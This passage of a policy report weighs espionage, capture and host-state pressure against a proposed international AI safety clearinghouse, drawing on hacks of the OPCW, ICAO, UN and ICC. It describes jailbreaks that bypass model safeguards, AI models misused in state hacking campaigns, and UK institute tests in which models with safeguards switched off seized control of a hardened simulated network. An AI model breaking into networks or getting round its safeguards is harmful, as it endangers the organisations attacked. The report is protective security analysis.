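# Espionage, capture and host-state pressure: the risks to an international AI safety clearinghouse

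## What an AI safety clearinghouse would hold and who would want it

An AI safety clearinghouse would collect safety information about AI systems from the companies that build the most capable models and the governments that oversee them, and pass it on under agreed rules. Many of these companies and governments distrust one another. If a company found that its newest model had broken out of a test environment, it would send a report to the clearinghouse, whose staff would check it, remove whatever the company needs to keep private and warn the members whose own systems might be at risk. Other fields have long had similar intermediaries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna receives confidential declarations of nuclear material from states that would not readily show them to their neighbours, and the World Health Organization in Geneva gathers reports of outbreaks and alerts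 its members.

No international AI safety clearinghouse exists, so anyone judging the risks to one has to work from what it would hold and what has happened to other organisations that hold rivals' secrets.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

Governments have so far agreed to something much smaller, a direct line between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how this would work. Within a week, Xi made a state visit to Washington and both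 governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American announcement came in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026).

The two announcements, both reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. The main difference is the name of the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council's English text uses "AI", although the White House had reported that both leaders agreed on the American term. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident, and the Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set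 up a new AI safety channel* (2026), called the one-page Chinese statement light on details. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", an objection that any clearinghouse with American members would have to overcome.

On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel and expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then reported a different result, an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,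 Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel.

So as of early December 2026, the two governments have only agreed to have a channel, as far as the public record shows. Neither appears to have published which office would answer, how quickly, or what the recipient may do with a notice. Lim and Kok also list the absence of companies, which would see most incidents first, as a gap. The problem of definitions extends beyond these two countries. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) observed in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an incident should go beyond national handling. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has since proposed a standard text template for the US–China line, with a list of whom to notify and examples of when to use it.

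### Two governments or a third party

The case for an intermediary starts with the fact that companies hold the information about AI incidents. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share open-source models. Two governments could share news of such an attack over a direct line only if someone at a company told one of them first. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in September the heads of two leading laboratories asked the UN Security Council for something wider. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed small agreements that every country could accept, then a way for countries to check one another's promises, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Neither proposal is a design for a clearinghouse, but it is hard to see how many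 distrustful parties could share reports quickly without an intermediary.

Rival laboratories have their own reason to want a clearinghouse. A company that finds a flaw in its model would rather not tell a competitor, because describing the flaw also reveals what the company is building. It might tell a clearinghouse that removes the company's name. The clearinghouse could also notice that three companies had faced the same attack without knowing about one another, which direct contact between two companies could not show.

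American companies already run a small version of such a clearinghouse. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. In March 2025 its member firms signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's categories have spread. Slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish "information sharing", a continuing multi-way exchange for learning and prevention, from "incident reporting", a formal notice to a designated authority. A clearinghouse would do the sharing and might receive the reports as well. But the Forum has no Chinese member, and it probably helps that its members answer largely to the same courts.

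Governments have not agreed on a neutral body either. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links state bodies that test AI models, held its first meeting under American leadership, and China was not among its founders. Each camp would see the other's organization as the wrong place to send secrets.

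*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by IAPS researchers Elmgren and Koh (2026) before the September summit, makes the best-developed argument for leaving the third party out. They want a voluntary line between the United States and China alone, because those two lead the field and every further party makes coordination harder and adds a political agenda. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes slow deterioration. The line would carry technical facts about dangers that both countries share, such as theft of a model by a third party or loss of control over one. Questions of blame and exchanges of intelligence would go elsewhere. Civilian agencies would run it, perhaps the State Department and CAISI,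 the US government's AI testing centre, on the American side, and the foreign ministry and internet regulator on the Chinese side.

Elmgren and Koh write about a line between governments and do not consider an intermediary, but their reasons also apply to a clearinghouse. Each new member is one more government to satisfy and one more place from which information can leak. Thurnherr (2025) makes the second point about the network of AI safety institutes (AISIs) in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*.

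The history that Elmgren and Koh themselves recount shows the weakness of a bilateral line. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the Hainan air collision in 2001. The defence ministries' telephone link needs 48 hours' notice, and China left it unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. A line between two capitals has no archive to steal and no staff to recruit, but either side can disable it by not answering. Elmgren and Koh propose regular exchanges outside emergencies so that the people at each end know one another. It is unclear whether that habit would survive a crisis over Taiwan.

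Several other analysts want to keep expectations low. When the two governments held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted relief from export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls for regular contact between specialists instead of bargaining. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* gives companies the largest role of these proposals. It recommends a standing dialogue modelled on an existing military agreement about encounters at sea, with seats for industry representatives in its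 subgroups.

For an urgent warning between Washington and Beijing, the bilateral hotline looks like the better tool because it is simpler and holds less to steal. But it does not provide a way to compare reports across laboratories or keep companies informed. The case for a clearinghouse therefore rests on material that a hotline would not carry, much of which is more sensitive than an alert.

### What would be in the files

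Thurnherr, of King's College London, proposes sorting information that would be useful to share by two questions: is it proprietary, and could a leak advance AI capabilities or raise security risks? If the answer to both is no, the information is a "No Brainer" and the institutes should share it by default. If the answers are unclear, it falls in a "Gray Area" and the institutes decide case by case. A clear yes to either makes it "High Trust" information, which an institute should keep from the network for now and perhaps show to a trusted ally. Thurnherr had in mind a network of mostly friendly governments. A clearinghouse that served both the United States and China would have to be stricter and treat some Gray Area information as High Trust.

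Incident alerts are the least sensitive of the five kinds of content if they give only the type of incident and its approximate time. Definitions of incidents are a No Brainer in the scheme, but detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies are High Trust, because they could reveal a company's weaknesses and so make its models easier to steal. In the first hours, a thief would learn from a detailed alert about an unfixed vulnerability and which company has it. A rival laboratory would get a sales argument, and possibly a hint of what the company's unreleased models can do. A government could prepare an accusation, or attack while the defenders were busy. The alert would lose most of its security value within days, once the company had repaired the fault, though the embarrassment can last for years.

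The clearinghouse would also hold results of dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Thurnherr places these results under High Trust before a model's release and in the Gray Area after it. Before release, a rival laboratory could learn from them what is coming and which lines of research had paid off. A government could learn how far ahead the other country's laboratories are, which its intelligence services presumably want to know already. A criminal would find out which model is worth stealing or tricking. Much of this value disappears at release, when outsiders can run their own tests. The detailed methods behind the results stay valuable longer, since a technique for drawing out a dangerous ability may work on the next model too.

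A clearinghouse would also hold working attacks on models' safeguards, often called jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Thurnherr's tables don't list them separately. The closest entry, detailed evaluation methods, is in the Gray Area, but an attack that the developer has not yet blocked surely belongs higher, because a thief can use it at once without further skill. A rival laboratory could use it honestly, to test its own models, or dishonestly, to get past a competitor's limits and collect output to train on. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of such copying, probably with "Chinese government awareness", and China rejected the accusation as groundless. With such an attack, a government could use another country's best models for its own hacking. A developer that keeps the model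 on its own servers may block the attack in days or weeks. Copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't be recalled, so the attack works on them indefinitely.

Many protective methods should be public. Risk management standards are No Brainers in the scheme, as is testing software like Inspect, from the UK's institute. Protective methods still rank above attacks because the details of a defence in use are sensitive: what the monitoring looks for, what it misses, and how a company guards its models. These details pose the disclosure dilemma, because sharing them would help everyone's defences but revealing them would harm their owner. A thief would learn where the gaps are. A rival laboratory would avoid expensive research and might also get a better product, because work that makes AI safer also makes it more reliable, as Thurnherr notes. A government's spies would learn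 which of their intrusions go unnoticed. The stolen details would also stay valuable longer than a jailbreak, which one repair can end, because the company would have to rebuild its defences, and that could take a year or more.

Access to the models themselves, or to their weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), ranks highest. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's consent and train the safeguards out of it, leaving little need for jailbreaks. Access through an interface gives away less, since the user can question the model but not keep it. Thurnherr classes both kinds of access as High Trust when the model is unreleased. With stolen weights, a rival laboratory would avoid much of the cost of training, and a government could quickly close a gap with a competitor. The weights' commercial value falls as better models appear, at the current pace within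 a year or so. Their capacity for harm falls more slowly, because a model that can find holes in software keeps that ability and becomes less dangerous only as its targets' defences improve.

All five kinds become more attractive when they are held in one place, because a spy who breaks into the clearinghouse gets every contributor's reports, already checked and sorted, instead of one laboratory's.

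### Three ways to go wrong

Espionage is taking information for a state or a company without the owner's consent. Hackers can do it from a distance. It can also be done by an insider, a person with authorised access who passes on, alters or withholds information for an outside party. For example, an analyst at the clearinghouse might photograph test results for an unreleased model and send them to an intelligence service, whose government would then know the model's abilities two months before launch. The clearinghouse would go on working as before and might never find out.

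Capture is lasting influence that makes an organisation serve one party's interests instead of its mandate. For example, one member state might pay 40 per cent of the budget and have its candidates run the incident unit for a decade. Reports about that state's companies might then take weeks to reach the other members, when reports about other companies take a day. This would involve no theft, and there would be an explanation for each delay.

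Host-state pressure comes from the country where the organisation has its offices or servers. For example, a host government that wants the name of a company that reported an incident anonymously might stop renewing the visas of foreign staff, then hint to the director that renewals would resume if the organisation handed over the file. Later sections cover what real host governments have done. How much of this pressure is lawful depends a good deal on what kind of body the founders create.

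### What kind of body

A treaty body is the strongest form. States negotiate and ratify a founding treaty, as they did for the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, and the new organisation has a legal existence separate from theirs. It normally signs a headquarters agreement with its host state, a treaty that sets out its immunities and the host's duties. Immunity means national courts may not hear cases against the organisation, or against its staff for their official acts, unless the organisation waives the protection. Inviolability means the host may not enter the premises or search the archives without consent. A 1946 convention sets out both rules for the United Nations and protects its archives "wherever located", which would help a body that keeps files on servers in another country. These protections are promises by states and do not prevent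 hacking. They also take time to obtain: governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, after years of negotiation, and it took effect only in 1997.

A body recognised by its host is quicker to set up than one created by treaty. The founders create an organisation under national law, and the host then grants it some of the privileges of a treaty body. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a private association under Swiss law, has had a headquarters agreement with Switzerland since 1993. The attraction for a clearinghouse is that companies could sit on its board alongside governments. However, the host must protect it only as far as it has agreed to, and other countries have no obligations to it unless they make agreements too. In the United States, the president can grant privileges to a qualifying organisation by executive order under a 1945 law, and can withdraw them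 the same way.

A private non-profit, such as the Frontier Model Forum, can start work within weeks but has no legal immunity. A court in its home country can order it to hand over documents, police with a warrant can search its offices, and it must follow local sanctions and export controls like any other firm. A laboratory in a rival country would have to assume that anything it sends may reach the host government.

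Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General and UN staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and each member state promises to respect this and not to try to influence them. The IAEA's founding statute has a similar rule and also bans staff from disclosing industrial secrets they learn through their work, a ban that a clearinghouse would want to copy. Neither text contains a penalty for a government that ignores the rule. The duty is hardest to keep for staff on secondment, who are lent by a government for a fixed period, because they will depend on that government for their next job and promotion. A private non-profit can write the same duty into its employment contracts, but no government will have promised to respect it.

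## Hacking, bugging and compromised equipment

Hackers have broken into organisations with every legal protection a clearinghouse could hope for. Governments have also tapped UN diplomats' telephones and sold encryption machines whose messages they could secretly read.

### Hackers at four organisations

The best-documented attempt, against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in April 2018, failed. The OPCW was then analysing the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in England. On 10 April four men arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers, according to DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). They hired a car, scouted the area around the OPCW's headquarters and on 13 April parked at the hotel next door, with the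 boot facing the building. Equipment for breaking into wifi networks was running in the boot, its antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf, when Dutch military intelligence stopped the men and escorted them out of the country, according to the Dutch defence ministry's account in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). Dutch agents had watched them since the scouting trip, according to The Journal, and the service's director said that the OPCW's security had held.

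Attribution is rarely this firm. Dutch agents found a receipt for a taxi to the airport from a Moscow base of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In October 2018 a US grand jury indicted seven GRU officers, including some of the men caught in The Hague, for hacking the OPCW and several sports bodies. No court has tried the men, so the charges remain accusations. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit "routine" and said Moscow had received no Dutch complaint at the time, according to Reuters' *Lavrov says Russians accused of spying in Netherlands were on 'routine' trip* (2018). The foreign ministry later said the men had come to test the Russian embassy's computer security, according to a news story preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles. That explanation does not seem to account for the hidden antenna next to the OPCW.

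The team's next target was a laboratory in Switzerland that was analysing the same nerve agent, according to the US Department of Justice. Spies who found a clearinghouse well guarded could likewise target the outside experts who check its reports. The OPCW also escaped because its host state had a duty to protect it and an intelligence service able to do so. The Dutch foreign ministry briefed the OPCW's director-general on 4 October, the day the operation became public, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* (2018). It is unclear whether the OPCW had heard anything in the preceding six months.

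In November 2016 a hacker took over the servers of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency in Montreal that sets standards for air travel, and used them to spread malicious software to government and airline computers. ICAO learned of the attack from outside. An analyst at the Aviation Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which the industry exchanges warnings about cyber threats, flagged it on 22 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Risks to Aviation 'Grossly Inaccurate,' says ICAO*. AFP's *UN aviation agency ICAO was ‘hacked by Chinese group’* credits the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin with the alert. If the Canadian broadcaster CBC described the analyst's role correctly, an industry clearinghouse detected an attack that ICAO had missed.

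The breach became public in 2019, when CBC published internal documents alleging that four members of ICAO's IT team tried to hide evidence of their own incompetence. According to Security Affairs, confidential sources told CBC that Secretary General Fang Liu had rejected internal advice to investigate the four and their superior. ICAO called the claims about the risks to aviation "grossly inaccurate".

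The documents name a member of Emissary Panda, an espionage group with ties to the Chinese government, as the most likely culprit. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese state-affiliated hackers infiltrate UN civil aviation body's servers* omits the qualifier "most likely" and adds that Liu was a former Chinese official. That background understandably made people suspicious, but the documents give embarrassment as the motive for the cover-up and don't show that anyone at ICAO acted for Beijing.

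Hackers broke into the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna in mid-July 2019, and the UN's own technicians sent out an alert on 30 August, according to Silicon UK's *United Nations Covered Up Hack*. The hackers probably entered through a known flaw in office software that the UN had failed to patch. A leaked internal document listed at least 40 compromised servers, including some at the human rights office, which collects sensitive information about abuses by governments. However, an official told the Associated Press that the human rights office was unharmed, according to Sophos' *UN hacked via unpatched SharePoint server*. Aamir's *Report reveals hackers infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year* puts the leak at an estimated 400 gigabytes. The hackers had wiped the system logs, which must have made it harder to find out what they took. The attack looked well resourced and some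 experts suspected a state, but nobody has publicly identified the hackers.

After a data breach at the UN, managers told staff to reset their passwords without saying why, according to Adams in *Leaked Report Reveals United Nations Suffered Major Data Breach*. Most staff learned the reason in January 2020 from The New Humanitarian, a news outlet that had obtained the leaked report. The UN then confirmed that it had kept the breach quiet, explaining that it had been unable to determine the breach's nature and scope. A treaty body may lawfully withhold this information. A company in Vienna that lost personal data would normally have had to tell a regulator within three days, but the UN's immunity prevents the regulator from enforcing that rule against it. If the founders of a clearinghouse want treaty status, they will have to write a duty to notify contributors into its rules, because no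 outside authority will impose one.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague was quicker to disclose an intrusion, announcing it in September 2023 within days of detecting it. A month later, it described the intrusion as a targeted attack "with the objective of espionage". The court had to cut its systems off from the internet and took weeks to recover, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media's *International Criminal Court attributes cyberattack to espionage* reported that the court had not found any loss of witness information or other sensitive data and had promised to contact anyone affected. The court did not say who was responsible or how long the intruders had been in its systems.

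A second attack came in late June 2025. The International Criminal Court announced within days that it had contained the attack, but gave no motive and did not say whether the intruders had taken anything (*ICC detects and contains new sophisticated cyber security incident*, 2025). The court has several powerful adversaries, but that does not identify the hackers. An alleged Russian officer tried to join the court as an intern in 2022, and the court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin six months before the first intrusion. By the second, the United States had sanctioned its prosecutor and several judges.

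CCDCOE's *ICC data breach (2023)* reports that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor warned, a month before the first intrusion became public, that altering data could obstruct justice as much as leaking it. An intruder who can edit a clearinghouse's files could likewise delete a true warning, or send every member a false one about a rival's model, and the members would have no easy way to tell.

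### American and British spying on the United Nations

The evidence against the United States and Britain comes mostly from their own documents and officials. In early 2003 Washington wanted the UN Security Council to authorise war against Iraq. On 31 January Frank Koza, an official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, sent a memo to its British counterpart, GCHQ. He announced a "surge" of eavesdropping on Council members and asked for British help. He singled out Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria, Guinea and Pakistan, whose votes were in doubt, and wanted anything that would reveal how they planned to vote and negotiate.

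Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked the memo, and the delegations learned of it when The Observer, a British newspaper, published it on 2 March. British prosecutors charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act and dropped the case in February 2004. The prosecution would have made little sense if the memo had been a forgery. The memo proves the request and the plan, but not how much the agencies collected. Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, Mexico's ambassador at the time, later said that American diplomats had known almost at once about a private meeting where six delegations had discussed a compromise.

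The claim that Britain bugged Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, has a single source. Clare Short, who had resigned from the British cabinet in 2003, told the BBC on 26 February 2004 that British agents had spied on Annan's office and that she had read transcripts of his conversations. The prime minister, Tony Blair, called her remarks deeply irresponsible and refused to say whether they were true. Annan's spokesman said such spying would be illegal and should stop if it was happening. Short is a serious witness because she was a minister and says she read the transcripts, but no document or inquiry has backed her up. It is also not known how any eavesdropping was done or how long it lasted.

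No listening device from Annan's office has ever come to light, but in December 2004 the UN confirmed that workers renovating a meeting room at its European headquarters in Geneva had found a sophisticated bug. Nobody has established who put it there.

Heads of technical agencies have been targets too. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that the Bush administration held dozens of intercepted calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats, and was searching them for grounds to oppose another term for him. This is perhaps the closest precedent for a clearinghouse, since the IAEA also holds secrets of rival states.

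In July 2009 the State Department sent a cable under the name of Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, asking American diplomats to collect UN officials' email addresses, credit card numbers, frequent-flyer numbers and work schedules, along with technical details of their communications systems, including passwords. After WikiLeaks published the cable in November 2010, the department did not dispute the text. Its spokesman said that American diplomats were not spies and that the list had come from outside the department. The cable shows what Washington wanted to know, though few diplomats may have acted on it. Such details would help an intelligence service follow an official's travels or break into an official's accounts.

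Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA give better evidence of access. In August 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported from them that the NSA had broken the encryption of the UN's internal video conferences in the summer of 2012. Within about three weeks the number of calls it could decrypt rose from 12 to 458. One document also described how the NSA had caught Chinese intelligence eavesdropping on the UN in 2011. In October 2013 the UN announced that Washington had assured it that the United States was not monitoring its communications and would not do so in future, but the assurance did not cover past monitoring.

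The number of known cases is a poor basis for ranking governments. The American and British operations became public because insiders leaked documents or spoke to reporters. Such leaks from Russian or Chinese agencies are much rarer, so the known Russian and Chinese operations are largely those that failed or that someone else detected. A clearinghouse should assume that every major power with an interest in its files, including its host state, would try to read them.

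### Equipment from an interested supplier

For almost fifty years, governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that an intelligence service secretly owned. It sold to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the firm for about $5.75 million through a foundation in Liechtenstein to hide their names. They then had many of the machines built with weakened ciphers, so that American and West German codebreakers could read the messages quickly but ordinary eavesdroppers still could not. Customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, Argentina's military government and, according to The Washington Post, the United Nations. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines.

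This account comes mainly from an internal CIA history that The Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF obtained and reported on in February 2020. The BND sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. Nobody told the customers, though some had reason to be suspicious. Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, and The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines. Many governments kept buying them anyway, perhaps because replacing a whole diplomatic cipher system is slow and expensive.

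In November 2020 the Control Delegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, reported that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG and that the firm exported machines with weak encryption. The Swiss service later used this knowledge to read foreign messages and cooperated with the Americans. The delegation considered the cooperation lawful but objected that the service had kept the secret from ministers until late 2019. It also held the government partly responsible for poor supervision.

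Switzerland is neutral and would be an obvious home for a clearinghouse, but its intelligence service knew for 25 years that a firm on Swiss territory was deceiving its customers, and benefited from the deception.

The allegations about the African Union (AU) are much less certain. China gave the AU its headquarters in Addis Ababa, which cost about $200 million and opened in January 2012. Chinese firms built it and supplied much of its computer network. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing anonymous sources inside the AU, reported that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and two in the morning. The newspaper said this had gone on for five years, until a technician noticed in January 2017 that the network was busiest when the offices were empty, and that a search had also found microphones in desks and walls. The AU replaced its servers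 and said nothing in public for a year.

China's ambassador to the AU called the report absurd. The AU's leaders backed China, and the chair of its commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, called the allegations false during a visit to Beijing. The AU's reliance on Chinese money may weaken that denial, but the charge remains unproved because nobody has published the traffic records or produced one of the microphones. In December 2020, Reuters reported on an internal AU memo about a separate incident, in which Japanese researchers had warned the AU that suspected Chinese hackers were copying footage from the building's security cameras. China's mission replied that the AU had never mentioned any hacking to it.

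Crypto AG's customers could not see the weakness in the encryption machines they bought, and an organisation that moves into a finished building can hardly check every wall for bugs. A clearinghouse's founders will be short of money, and some government will probably offer them free premises, or a company free computing. Any supplier of servers, chips or cloud storage has a home government that might pressure it, so replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one would only change which members are worried.

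### How much security each kind of file needs

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most widely used security scale for AI companies in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Each of the scale's five levels describes a set of defences by the strongest kind of attacker it would probably stop, and RAND classifies attackers by their people, time, money and existing access. RAND designed the scale only for model weights. The right-hand column of the table below applies it to a clearinghouse's other files, and those placements are this report's judgement, not RAND's.

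| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop | What a clearinghouse could keep at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Published standards and testing software |
| 2 | One professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Brief alerts that give only the type and time of an incident |
| 3 | A criminal group of about ten experts with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Detailed reports on repaired faults, and test methods for released models |
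| 4 | A state's ordinary operation, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Unrepaired faults, working jailbreaks, test results before release, and details of defences in use |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Model weights |

The fourth row contains most of what would make a clearinghouse useful. A state would readily run an ordinary intelligence operation to get test results for a rival's unreleased model, and the Russian team outside the OPCW shows that states send officers abroad for less valuable information. Stealing a jailbreak that a single fix can disable might not justify years of work by a thousand people, but stealing model weights would.

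RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach security level 5 and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. A secretariat with a small budget won't do better than the companies, so it should not hold model weights. Its experts could test a model on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. Even level 4 looks ambitious for the secretariat, given that hackers got into dozens of UN servers in 2019 through an unpatched flaw.

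The clearinghouse also has to keep its files apart. If brief alerts and working jailbreaks share a network, an intruder who gets in through the poorly protected alerts may reach everything else. To prevent this, the clearinghouse would have to either protect every file at level 4 or split its holdings into compartments, each open only to named people who need it, with separate machines for the most sensitive files.

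### Attacks run by AI

RAND's figures for people and money predate AI models that can do much of a hacker's work. In 2025 China-linked groups used Anthropic's model Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call this the first publicly reported large-scale AI-assisted operation. It targeted about thirty organisations, according to the *Cyber Brief (November 2025)* from CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions' computers.

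The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, describes more than ten days of trouble with payroll, leave requests and translation, partly because the Commission took services offline to protect them. The Commission had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data. Four days after confirming the attack, it warned outside users of a training website that the attackers had taken names and email addresses, but it did not yet know how many people the leak affected, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026).

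Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Politico reported that they had used ARTEX, a free tool released in July 2026 that directs commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. CERT-EU has called it "highly likely" that someone used ARTEX against the institutions it protects, but has not confirmed that it was used against the Commission. The FBI says that some intrusions with the tool have gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. A spokesman defended the Commission's month of silence by saying that publicity can weaken defensive measures. That is a fair point for an ordinary office, but a clearinghouse that kept quiet for a month would leave contributors unaware that their secrets had leaked.

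Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of them exploited new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A test result published on 1 December makes this less reassuring for organisations that repair known flaws promptly than it was in November.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far AI models can break into simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has separate corporate, management and research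 areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. The NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had one goal, administrative control of the research systems, and no human help.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides running existing tools, the models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen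 on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who heads AISI, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Some of the test's conditions made the task easier than a real attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists them from the institute's technical report. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary OpenAI customer could not simply repeat the result. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A network set-up error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test therefore shows more about what a model can do once inside a network than about how it would get in. In practice, a stolen password or an insider might provide that access.

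The test also had no human defenders watching. This is the biggest caveat for a bank or a ministry with a security team on duty all night, but it probably matters less for a small secretariat. Outsiders told ICAO about its intruder, and the UN took more than a month to find its own. A median run that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would end before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, and without a weekend shift, somebody else would control the network by the time staff returned on Monday. The test did include automated protection, which a small body would most likely rely on, and it did not stop the models.

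AISI also warns that the range is unlike most real organisations because it is small and runs entirely on its own premises, without cloud services. A clearinghouse might look very much like it. Chinese members would object to storing files on an American company's cloud, and American members to a Chinese one, so the founders could well decide to run their own servers. They would then give up the large security teams that cloud companies employ. A working office would also have old software and staff who click on bad links, which the range lacked and which would usually help an attacker.

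Intelligence services may not need OpenAI's permission to get a model without safeguards. Some could build or steal one, and the NCSC reports that hackers already use cheap open models and illegal resellers of commercial ones. The open models may not yet match GPT-6.2 Astra, but its predecessors went from failing every run on the range to solving it within a few releases. AISI did not measure how much a model could help a skilled human attacker, but it expects models would do better than in its tests if they had human guidance or a bigger budget.

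RAND's second level assumes a lone professional with up to $10,000, which would pay for nearly sixty median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. RAND's scale also counts skill and access, so the model would not give every lone hacker the abilities of an intelligence service. But the budget suggests that defences built to stop a lone hacker in 2024 could now face attacks that once took a team, and a secretariat that planned to rely on such defences to protect detailed incident reports would have to reconsider. After the test, the NCSC advised putting less on the internet and installing security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A secretariat with two or three technicians would struggle to do that all year, and the files in the fourth row of the table probably belong on machines with no internet connection.

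## Staff who are planted, recruited or pressured

A machine with no internet connection keeps out distant hackers, but staff still have to read the files on it. An insider already has a pass and a password, and can ask colleagues what a report left out.

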